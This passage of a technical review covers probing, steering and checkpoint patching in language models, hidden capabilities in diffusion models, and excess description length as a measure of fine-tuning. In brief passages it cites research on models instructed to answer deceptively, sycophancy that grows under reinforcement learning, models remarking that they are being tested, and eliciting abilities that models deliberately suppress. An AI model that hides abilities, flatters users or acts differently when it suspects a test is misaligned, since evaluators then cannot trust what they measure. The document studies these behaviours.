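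Patching the summary token, by contrast, changed the answer only in the final layers, even though probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the token is still receiving information from the object tokens in the middle layers, so later updates may override a patch. By the final layers, the summary token has received the count, and the copies left in the object tokens no longer affect the answer. Information can therefore be readable but unused in one token at one layer while the model uses the same information elsewhere.

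The effective middle-layer tokens probably contain only part of the count. When Huang and Chang patched one from a three-object image into a one-object image, the model's answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A probe that must predict the exact count can perform poorly on a signal that still raises the model's answer.

A single probe may also mix directions that matter with others that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth and broke it down into features from a sparse autoencoder. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively, then removed different sets of features:

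| Features removed | Answers that flipped between "true" and "false" |
|---|---|
| Important to both the probe and the model's output | 13–27% |
| Important mainly to the probe | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the top row partly because small changes to them had a large estimated effect on the output, so those features' lead over the others is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the output was most sensitive to.

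### When a readable direction gains an effect during training

The models above had finished training. Xun's *Lagged Coupling* examines when in training a readable direction begins to affect the answer. It covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. For Pythia-2.8B, it uses verified files in place of the duplicated ones. One of the four task families tests a contrast in answer format by itself. The others add distracting cues, a learned expectation that favors another answer, or interference from a related but wrong pattern.

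For each model, checkpoint and task family, Xun trained a probe for the target property and measured how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance). To measure the information in the output, he computed

s = logit of the designated answer − highest logit of any other token

and scored how well s made the same distinction. Finally, he added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations and measured the average change e in s. He expressed this as

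z = (e − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

and counted values between −2 and 2 as no detectable effect.

The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from the first checkpoint. The same information appeared much later in the output:

| Model | Output score at step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
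| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It helped in one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), but the effect was gone by step 16,000. In four others, all at steps 1,000 or 2,000, it pushed the model away from the right answer.

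About two of 48 tests should fall outside the band by chance, so the single positive result means little. The early harm seems more likely to be real, because all 12 effects at the first two checkpoints are negative, including those too small to detect individually. From step 16,000 on, 15 of 24 effects are positive, but none is large enough to detect individually.

A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 found the same order with smaller differences. Xun calls the replication weak, following a rule set in advance for replications with fewer than three model sizes. He had also planned two tests of whether control over the answer emerges at a single point that shifts with model size or training time, but both were inconclusive.

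It is doubtful that the early probes found a concept the models had learned. The tasks are narrow contrasts in answer format, and a probe may distinguish the cases by the wording of the prompt, which can be read even from an untrained network's activations. Xun didn't test the untrained models at step 0. If probes scored 0.99 there too, the long delay before steering worked would be weak evidence that concepts form before models use them.

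Steering Pythia-2.8B at the end of training had no detectable effect (z = −0.56), even though the model's output distinguished the cases with a score of 0.968. Information about the answer was therefore reaching the output, so the edit must have missed the route the model used or been too weak to affect it.

Steering strength is a particular problem when comparing checkpoints. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end. An oversized push might explain some of the early harm. Xun reports that where steering had no detectable effect, stronger and weaker pushes had none either, but he doesn't say which strengths he tried. Scaling the push to the activations at each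 checkpoint, as in *Knocked Off Course*, would make the comparison fairer.

### Why a good direction for reading may be a poor one for writing

Steering along a probe's direction can have no effect even when the model uses the concept. Suppose a concept raises or lowers the first of two activations by 1, and the same random noise affects both. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the noise. If the later layers depend on the sum of the two, they still use the concept, because it changes the first activation. But steering along the probe's direction raises the first activation and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. Steering along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept would work here, because it changes only the first activation.

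Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for how much steering raises the probability of words that express a concept. For a small push along v,

change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts a change in the activations into changes in the logits, r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others, and σ is a standard deviation. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The factors measure whether the push affects the output (capacity), whether the concept's words can become more likely in this context (responsiveness), and whether the push favors those words over others (alignment).

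Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The typical probe direction had 38% more capacity than a random direction, and directions computed as differences between average activations had 90% more. Shafran and Geva then restricted probes to the directions that most affect the output. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered classification accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

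Poor capacity or alignment could explain Xun's results. Responsiveness is a less likely explanation, because he measured the difference between two tokens' logits, which can change even when both are very improbable.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found the same mismatch when steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct under conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases succeeded at a rate of 0.156, compared with 0.530 for the average direction of several probes.

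However, choosing a better direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven methods of steering a model toward correct answers, and none worked consistently. One method, trained by reinforcement learning, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. A probe for correctness may instead detect that a question is easy or that an answer looks typical, and strengthening that signal wouldn't help the model answer correctly.

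### How little of an activation the next prediction needs

Instead of testing one direction, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, look for the parts of an activation that are enough for a stated purpose. They split activations into components and give each a weight between 0 and 1. They then choose the weights to minimize

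loss for the purpose + λ × sum of the weights

so a component keeps a high weight only if it helps enough to justify the penalty. After rebuilding the activations from the weighted components, they run the rest of the model on new text.

They did this for seven models at eight checkpoints and six layers each. The models include three Pythia models and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The table gives medians for three of the purposes:

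| What the components must preserve | Components kept | Reconstruction error | Loss of prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| Predictions made by a simple map from the activation straight to the output layer | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 points |
| The full model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

Replacing every activation with the average activation would give a reconstruction error of 1. The 6.6% of components that preserve the model's predictions therefore reproduce almost none of the variation in the activations. Most of what a probe could read at a given layer may be unnecessary for predicting the next token.

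The size of the gap depends partly on the method. The same penalty applies to every purpose, and it can remove more components when the loss is numerically small. But the purpose in the middle row has the same kind of loss as the one in the bottom row and still needs 83.4% of the components, so the loss's units alone probably don't explain the gap.

A small set of components can be sufficient even if the intact model also uses others. If the activations hold two copies of some information, for example, either copy might be enough, although the model normally uses both. Bernas and colleagues also scored only one prediction per text. Recognizing a test might have no effect on the next word but lead to a remark two hundred words later, and the components that represent the test would then look dispensable by this measure.

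Bernas and colleagues didn't follow individual concepts from one checkpoint to the next, so their results don't show when a model starts using a given concept, despite the paper's title. The overall trends also differ between models. Keeping only the selected components changed the predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less at later checkpoints in EuroBERT-210M.

### Joining the layers of two checkpoints

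Patching between checkpoints can show more directly what the earlier one lacks. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, joins the earlier layers of one checkpoint to the later layers of another. A base model and a model trained from it continue the same prompt until their most likely next tokens first differ. At that point, Zhou runs all four combinations of earlier and later layers and measures

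Y = logit of the trained model's token − logit of the base model's token

Zhou then calculates how much Y rises when the trained model's later layers replace the base model's. Zhou does this both with the base model's earlier layers and with the trained model's. If the two rises are about equal, the new later layers work just as well on what the base model's earlier layers already compute as on what the trained model's earlier layers compute.

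| Trained model | Rise after the base model's earlier layers | Rise after its own earlier layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2 comes from Llama 3.1 8B, and its later layers work on activations from that base model, which never had the mathematics training. The base model's earlier layers already seem to supply what these later layers need, which would fit a representation that was present but not linked to the output. A simpler possibility is that the later layers favor certain mathematical tokens whatever activations they receive, which would also produce a large rise. Feeding them the base model's activations from an unrelated prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

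The later layers of the instruction-tuned models depended much more on earlier layers that had changed with them. To study one cause of this dependence, Zhou fine-tuned two base models to give answers in one of four formats. The requests for a format used ordinary words in one version of the training data and invented codes such as "DAX" in the other, but the target responses were identical. The codes increased the difference by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it rose in all six pairs of training runs. A plausible reason is that a base model already represents "answer in JSON", but its earlier layers have to learn what "DAX" means. So two fine-tuned models can give the same answers even though one had much more to learn in its earlier layers.

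These numbers come from the tokens where two checkpoints first disagree, so they don't describe typical tokens. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the difference was 56% as large as at the first. Zhou's combined networks also never generated whole answers.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how much a remark such as "I think the answer is B" raises the probability of B when B is wrong. This effect grew from the DPO checkpoint to the reinforcement learning checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, they swapped only the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers. These patterns determine how much information each token takes from the others. The swap moved the effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions.

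The first controls for Tulu cast doubt on this, because some random sets of six layers moved the effect just as far. Those sets all included layer 17, which contains a head that plays a major part in the behavior. Gupta and colleagues then fixed new rules that excluded this layer and drew 20 more random sets for each model, none of which moved the effect by as much as 30%. Fixing the rules before running the new controls makes the result more credible, although the failure of the first controls had prompted the new rules.

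Base models also followed such remarks in plain text, and copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a post-trained model barely changed the behavior. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how strongly these models use a mechanism they already had.

Dahiya and Blondin took the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in a finished Pythia model and copied its weights into the early checkpoint that prefers that name. This one change produced 35–68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, depending on the model's size. The early checkpoint already computed enough for the head to be useful, but the remaining improvement required changes elsewhere in the network.

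## Eliciting the behavior without changing the weights

Dahiya and Blondin changed the early checkpoint's weights by copying in a head, which brought some of the later training with it. Elicitation leaves the weights alone. Researchers change the prompt, draw more samples or alter the activations, and see whether the early checkpoint shows the behavior. If it does, they still have to rule out that their method supplied it. The table orders the methods by how much they add, from least to most.

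| Method | How it could supply the behavior | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | The new wording hints at the answer | The same wording where the behavior would be wrong |
| Worked examples in the prompt | The model copies the examples or learns the task from them | Irrelevant examples in the same format |
| Starting the answer for the model | The opening words already express the behavior | The same opening on inputs that don't call for it |
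| Reasoning before the answer | The model works out something it had not stored | Questions whose answers can't be worked out |
| Repeated sampling | Guessing eventually succeeds | The same samples, marked against another question's answer |
| Adding a direction to the activations | The direction itself carries the behavior | Random directions of the same length |

Using the same method on a much earlier checkpoint is another control, and it works for every row. If a prompt elicits remarks about testing from a checkpoint that has barely begun pretraining, the prompt probably supplied them. Failure at the early checkpoint is weaker evidence, because the checkpoint may be unable to follow hints or examples at all. For the failure to be informative, the checkpoint should at least respond to the same method on an easier task.

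### Prompts and samples

Rewording helps when the original question requires a skill other than the one under study. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compares three ways to test what models know about language: asking them in words, comparing the probabilities they give to sentences, and reading their activations. Models did worst when asked in words. Instruction tuning narrowed the gap, mainly by improving the answers. A researcher who compared models before and after tuning only by asking them in words could mistake better question answering for new knowledge of language.

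A worked example can have a large effect just by showing the answer format. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B got an F1 score of 0.525 out of 1 on a four-way classification task with no examples, and 0.865 with one. One example shows at most one of the four classes, so it is very unlikely to have taught the task, and the model probably needed only the format. Giving the model an irrelevant example in the same format would test this directly. With eight examples the score fell back to 0.553, as the model again gave malformed answers, so testing only zero and eight examples would have missed the ability.

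The effect of examples can also change back and forth during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests models on eight classification datasets with flipped labels, so that a model has to follow the examples against its usual associations. Checkpoints of OLMo 3 and another model family, Apertus, alternated between following the examples and falling back on memorized patterns. An OLMo 3 32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalized consistently better than one at 4.9 trillion. If worked examples fail at one checkpoint, it is therefore worth trying them at neighboring checkpoints before concluding anything about that point in training.

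Whether it is fair to start the model's answer for it depends on how much the supplied words give away. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows facts through 105 checkpoints, from pretraining to the final post-trained model, and ends nearly every prompt with "Answer:". This shows the model where to answer but reveals nothing about the fact. In the opening case, starting the response with "This looks like a test" would supply the whole behavior. "This message looks like" is more neutral, but a model might continue it with "a test" whatever the message. Starting responses to ordinary user messages with the same words would show how often that happens.

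Park and colleagues cite work on BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for language models, in which models that had done poorly improved greatly when prompted to reason step by step. This is fair evidence that a checkpoint can solve such problems, but it doesn't establish that the checkpoint had stored the answers, because it may have derived them from other facts while reasoning.

Repeated sampling adds nothing to the prompt, but picking out the successes requires knowing the answer. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Scoring the same ten samples against another question's answer shows how much of the success is luck.

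### The hidden-capabilities experiment

Park and colleagues' experiment with colored circles shows most clearly that a checkpoint can have an ability that plain prompts don't bring out. They trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, on 2,048 images for each combination of size and color except small and blue. The prompts were lists of numbers for size and color, and a separately trained classifier judged the images.

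Plain prompts for small blue circles eventually worked in some of the five runs, from about 8,000 steps, whereas two other methods worked in every run from about 6,000. One of these changes the vector h that the model's input module computes from the prompt:

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

To find the blue component, they fed an extreme blue into the same module and projected h onto the result. They found the component for "large" similarly, and tried four values each for α and β. The other method exaggerates the prompt. If blue was normally (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, they tried five settings up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) and reported the best result.

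One of the five settings was the ordinary one, so exaggeration could hardly do worse than plain prompts. But having several tries can't explain the success after about 6,000 steps, because the same search failed before then. Those failures serve as the control on a much earlier checkpoint.

The result might come from a weak response to color that strengthens gradually during training, with exaggerated prompts crossing the classifier's threshold before plain ones. Stronger exaggeration should then work earlier than mild exaggeration, but a result that reports only the best setting can't show this. Park and colleagues have some evidence against a purely gradual change. They varied classifier-free guidance, a standard way of strengthening a prompt's influence on the image, and the models went through a sharp transition at every strength.

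They describe that transition by plotting how often a model gets the color right against how often it gets the size right. When asked for the unseen combination, the model first moves toward a combination it has seen. If the sizes differ more clearly than the colors in the training images, for example, it tends to draw small red circles. The path then turns abruptly toward small blue circles, at the point when the two interventions begin to work.

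Park and colleagues therefore divide learning into two phases. The model first learns to vary size and color independently, after which some change to its internal vectors can produce the unseen combination. It then learns to produce the right internal vectors from the plain prompt, which can take much longer or never happen.

The patching experiment described earlier tested this second phase. When the input module from the end of training made an earlier checkpoint succeed, the rest of the network must already have been able to produce the behavior given a better input. Before about 6,000 steps, even the fully trained module wasn't enough. The patch didn't work this way in every run. The researchers report success in runs whose final checkpoint responded to plain prompts, which makes sense, since a module that never learned to handle the prompt can't provide useful input to the rest of the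 network. They conclude only that the roles of the two parts "might" separate in some runs.

Vague training prompts lengthened the second phase. In an experiment with shapes, the researchers hid the color in half the prompts for red triangles, then asked for blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while plain prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

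The gap was larger for CelebA, a dataset of photographs of faces. The training images showed men with and without hats, but women only without hats. At the end of training, after two million steps, plain prompts for women with hats still mostly produced women without hats. Changing the internal vectors began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 steps. Anyone who tested the final model only with plain prompts would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

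### Tests in language models since

The nearest counterpart in language models is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" the next token should be "9". Some of the smallest models never learned this. Those that did learned it abruptly, at different times depending on the starting point.

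They then took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that succeeded and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, which still failed. Using the 16 most effective heads, they recovered most of the missing performance. As in Park and colleagues' patching experiment, the failing checkpoint already had much of what the task needed.

However, the patch supplied an important part of the task, because the imported patterns come from a model that already locates the answer in the sequence. The earlier checkpoint mostly had to copy what it attended to. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which made success more likely. They patched only the checkpoint immediately before the change. Trying the same patterns on much earlier checkpoints would show whether the rest of the mechanism also appears at a consistent time across runs, as it did in the image models.

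In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order from Park's. They computed a direction for anger at successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model CrystalCoder and added it to the activations. This steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply, but earlier checkpoints could already express anger when prompted to. The same kind of steering lowered accuracy on reasoning questions early in training and raised it later.

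The early steering failures may be due more to a poorly estimated direction than to the model, since the estimated direction for anger looked like noise before 48% of pretraining. She and colleagues also used the same steering strength for all checkpoints. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, which may partly explain the ability to express anger on request. Still, the result is a useful warning that steering can miss an ability that a prompt brings out.

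*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction from an earlier checkpoint that increases backtracking only in the later one. A model backtracks when it stops in the middle of its reasoning and tries something else. The researchers ran the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on reasoning text written by a model fine-tuned from it, and took the difference between the base model's activations shortly before backtracking and its average activations. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it backtrack more, but it didn't make the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. A direction derived from the fine-tuned model didn't make the base model backtrack either.

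This fits a checkpoint that represents something relevant but doesn't use it to backtrack. It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the experiment measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait". Random noise also raised that count, though much less than the direction did.

### When training the direction supplies the behavior

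Ward and colleagues computed their direction by averaging activations. Other researchers train directions to produce the later model's output, which makes it harder to say that the earlier checkpoint already had the behavior. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a single trained vector at one layer recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The weights stay fixed, but the vector may contain thousands of trained numbers, so training it is in effect a small amount of fine-tuning.

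Even an untrained vector can specify a task for a model. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes extracting a vector from a prompt with worked examples and inserting it into a prompt without any. The paper argues that the inserted vector acts like a single worked example. It therefore needs the same controls as an example in the prompt.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2025) used trained vectors to make base models reason more like later models. They sorted the sentences in a later model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector to make the base model predict the later model's next token wherever the two models disagreed. During testing, the base model wrote the text while the later model ran alongside it. When they disagreed about the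 next token, the later model's activations determined which vector to add.

For four base models paired with models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the difference in mathematics scores. For four paired with models that had imitated another model's reasoning, it recovered 11%. The controls used two of the reinforcement learning pairs:

| What the researchers changed | Share of the gap recovered, 1.5 and 32 billion parameters |
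|---|---|
| Nothing | About 77% for both |
| Added a vector from a random category | 20–28% |
| Replaced the vectors with random directions | −28% and −13% |
| Added the vectors at random positions | −8% and 28% |

The controls show that the particular vectors matter and that arbitrary disturbance doesn't help. But the random directions were untrained, so they can't show how much of the behavior came from the trained vectors themselves. The later model also determined which vector to add and when, which is part of reasoning well. Venhoff and colleagues accept this, and conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught the model when to use operations it already had.

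The 11% result is more helpful because it shows that the procedure can't produce just any behavior. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find good vectors for those models. A stricter test would be to train vectors the same way on a checkpoint from much earlier in pretraining. If those vectors recovered nearly as much, the gain would more likely come from training the vectors.

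### Why adding "blue" worked and probe directions mostly did not

Steering along probe directions rarely had a detectable effect in Xun's Pythia models. A push of length 1 never moved the answer score by more than 0.016 logits on average. Several differences from the image experiment probably contribute to this result.

The most important may be where the direction came from. Park and colleagues obtained "blue" from the module that tells the rest of the network which color to draw. Training had already made later layers respond to that module's output. Later layers may respond much less to a probe direction, the problem of low capacity that Shafran and Geva describe. Bernas and colleagues give an approximation for how much a small change δ in an activation alters the model's predictions:

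change in predictions ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The change in predictions is measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. G describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. Where G is close to zero, even a large δ barely changes the predictions. Training a probe does not take G into account.

The image model also had only one source of information about the requested color, and the researchers edited that source. A language model can carry the same information in several tokens and layers, so if only one of them is edited, the others may still determine the answer. Xun's results come from intervening at a single place, so they don't rule out that a broader intervention would work.

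The concepts were simpler too. Size and color varied independently in the images that Park and colleagues designed, whereas a concept such as anger may not correspond to any one direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested directions from seven types of prompt. All had the intended effect on average, but often the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences in activations between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that cleaner separation between the two kinds of example predicts better steering across model families. Separation can't be enough, though, because Xun's probes separated their examples almost perfectly.

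These differences suggest a better test for language models. One could take the direction from a prompt that already produces the behavior in another context, add it where the model normally receives that information, and scale it to the activations at each checkpoint. Nobody has yet run Park and colleagues' full set of comparisons on a language model in this way, so their hypothesis that generative models in general have hidden capabilities has only partial support for language models.

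### How the methods ranked on known abilities

Nobody knows beforehand whether an early checkpoint has a hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing two kinds of language model known to have an ability that they didn't normally show. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the ability in both kinds, while steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked for the kind whose ability was harder to elicit. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

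| Task | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, both kinds of model | Prompting | Steering |
| Writing code, the harder kind of model | Fine-tuning | Prompting and steering |

So a method that intervenes more deeply doesn't necessarily elicit more. Steering ranked below prompting here, as it did for early checkpoints in She and colleagues' study, but it worked far better than plain prompts in the image models. The ranking also may not hold for checkpoints from ordinary training. These models had abilities that were available but suppressed, whereas an early checkpoint may never have connected a representation to its output, and a prompt that gets around suppression may not make up for that missing connection.

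### What failed elicitation shows

When every method fails, the result is an upper bound on how often the behavior appears under those methods. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts and draw 1,000 independent samples with each, and none shows the behavior. For one prompt chosen in advance, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%, as before. For a bound that holds for all 20 prompts at once with 95% confidence, each prompt gets a twentieth of the allowed 5% error:

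(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05/20, so p ≈ 6/n

The bound is then about 0.6% for each of the 20 prompts. Drawing more samples from those prompts doesn't extend the bound to any other prompt.

If researchers try 20 prompts and keep the best one, its success rate will overstate how well it works, just as picking the best of many layers overstates a probe's accuracy. They should therefore measure the rate again on new samples and questions. The new rate shows what the checkpoint can do with that prompt, and a better prompt might raise it.

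Positive controls make a failed search more informative, as they do for probes. One control is to check that the same methods succeed on a comparable ability that the checkpoint has. Another is to check that they elicit the behavior itself at a slightly later checkpoint where plain prompts still fail. Park and colleagues had the second kind. Both of their interventions worked after 6,000 steps in runs where plain prompts never did, so their failures before that point are fairly good evidence that the ability was missing. They also claim that no way of prompting the model could have produced the images before then, but they tried only a few.

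## Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint and measuring how much it had to learn

When prompts and interventions fail to elicit a behavior, researchers can fine-tune the checkpoint, which Hofstätter and colleagues recommend doing whenever possible. But fine-tuning can also teach the behavior, as in Lewis's finkish lack, where testing an object for a disposition it lacks gives it that disposition. If the behavior appears, researchers then have to ask how much of it came from the fine-tuning.

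It's better to measure how much a model had to learn in bits than by the number of examples, which people often use, because even 1,000 examples can hold a lot of information. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports strong reasoning performance after fine-tuning on just 1,000 samples, and describes the most natural explanation as being that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. But suppose, with invented numbers, that each sample is a worked solution of 5,000 tokens, and that the model's loss on them averages 0.05 bits per token more than its final loss. The model would then have absorbed about 250,000 bits.

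### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain how to count them. They record the model's loss on each new example just before training on it. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Training may then continue for more passes over the same data. Finally, they measure the finished model's average loss on held-out test examples and compute

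EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the weights just before training on example i, which has question xᵢ and answer yᵢ. The finished weights are θ*, and n is the number of training examples.

The sum is the total code length for sending all the answers in Voita and Titov's scheme, in which Alice and Bob train identical models as the answers are sent. The subtracted term is the code length for n new answers under the finished model. The difference, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much the model learned from the training answers that also helps on new questions. Memorizing an example can't shorten its own encoding, because its loss is recorded before the model trains on it.

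In an invented example, two checkpoints are fine-tuned on 1,000 four-choice questions. Both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer, equivalent to guessing, and end at 0.2. One improves abruptly after 4 examples, while the other improves evenly over all 1,000.

| | Abrupt improvement | Even improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses before training on each example | 4 × 2 + 996 × 0.2 ≈ 207 bits | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 bits |
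| Final test loss × 1,000 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Excess description length | About 7 bits | About 900 bits |

Tests before and after fine-tuning would give the same results for both checkpoints, although one absorbed about 125 times as much information as the other.

A low EDL can also mean that a checkpoint has learned very little. If the slow learner stops after 100 examples, its loss has fallen only to 1.82. Its losses sum to about 191 bits, and subtracting 100 × 1.82 leaves 9 bits, close to the fast learner's 7. EDL is therefore hard to interpret without the final loss. The fairest comparison is how many bits each checkpoint needs to reach the same performance.

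### Random labels, single examples, rare inputs and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to explain what EDL does and doesn't count. If the answers to four-choice questions are random, a model that gives each option equal probability has a loss of 2 bits per answer both throughout training and on the test, so its EDL is zero however long it trains. If the model memorizes the training answers and becomes overconfident, its test loss rises and EDL can be negative, so it's best to stop training before that happens.

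Random labels make a good control, but the measured learning may not be exactly zero for a checkpoint that already knows the real answers. The checkpoint starts out confident in those answers, which the random labels often contradict. Learning to spread its probability evenly also lowers its loss on new random labels, which counts as a few bits of real learning.

A single example can sometimes settle which rule a task follows. A prompt containing "2 + 2", for instance, might call for the sum or a description of the problem, and one answer can show which. Donoway and colleagues state that one example adds at most log₂ k bits to EDL, where k is the number of possible answers, but can remove log₂ m bits of uncertainty among m rules. Their illustration assumes that only one rule fits the observed answer and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible answers. Both assumptions can hold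 only if there are as many rules as answers. With 1,024 equally likely rules spread evenly over four answers, one example still leaves 256 rules, and identifying the right one takes at least five examples. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicts the observed answer, an ideal learner assigns that answer a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding it takes 10 bits.

A standard result is that an ideal Bayesian learner needs at most −log₂ p extra bits in total to learn a rule, where p is the probability it gave that rule at the start. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely rules, it needs at most 10 extra bits to learn any one of them, however many examples follow. A network isn't an ideal learner, but this result suggests that a low EDL means the checkpoint was already inclined toward the rule, either because pretraining had taught it or because networks learn such rules easily.

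Rare inputs contribute little to the average test loss. If a rule saves 1.8 bits on one question in 100, learning it lowers the average by only 0.018 bits. Remarks about tests might be relevant to only a small share of ordinary prompts, so the average loss on a test set drawn from all prompts would barely change if the checkpoint learned to make them. The training and test sets should therefore both contain enough prompts where the behavior could appear.

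Learning the answer format also costs bits. In an invented task, the format costs 3 bits per answer at first, falling evenly to zero over 10 examples, while the content costs 2 bits, falling evenly to zero over 1,000:

| Training examples | EDL from format | EDL from content | Total per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 bits | 0.1 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 100 | 15 bits | 10 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 1,000 | 15 bits | 1,000 bits | 1.0 bits |

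With up to 100 examples, the model mostly learns the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Experiments with and without prior knowledge

*Bits That Count*, the companion paper, applies EDL to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. When a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacks, to a comparable level, takes orders of magnitude more information.

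The best evidence comes from deliberately changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task, using excess description length (EDL). The earlier training reduced EDL by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled the model's prior knowledge, the reduction can't be due to a difference between model families. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

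This shows that prior knowledge reduces the amount of fine-tuning a model needs, but other things might too. The researchers had also only just taught the skill, so it may have been easier to bring out than something the model picked up from scattered documents in pretraining.

Donoway and colleagues also use the shape of the learning curve. They fine-tune on datasets of different sizes and plot EDL divided by the number of examples. For elicitation, this falls steadily as the dataset grows, since the first examples supply nearly everything the model needs. For teaching, it first rises. They explain the rise with a task made up of K equally common concepts, each of which costs Δ extra bits until the model has encountered it once. After n examples, the expected total is

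EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts, the total per example is about 0.05Δ after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30Δ after about 179, and falls to 0.10Δ after 1,000.

The shape is less useful for a checkpoint that already has part of the ability. Suppose it knows 90 of the 100 concepts. Only 10 can contribute to EDL, but new examples still come from all 100, so the formula becomes

EDL ≈ 10Δ[1 − (1 + n/100)e^(−n/100)]

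The curve peaks at the same place but is a tenth as high, so judged by shape alone, this checkpoint looks like one with no knowledge of the task. The opposite mistake is possible in the format example above, where the total per example falls as the number of examples rises from 10 to 100. That looks like elicitation even though the model has barely begun to learn the content.

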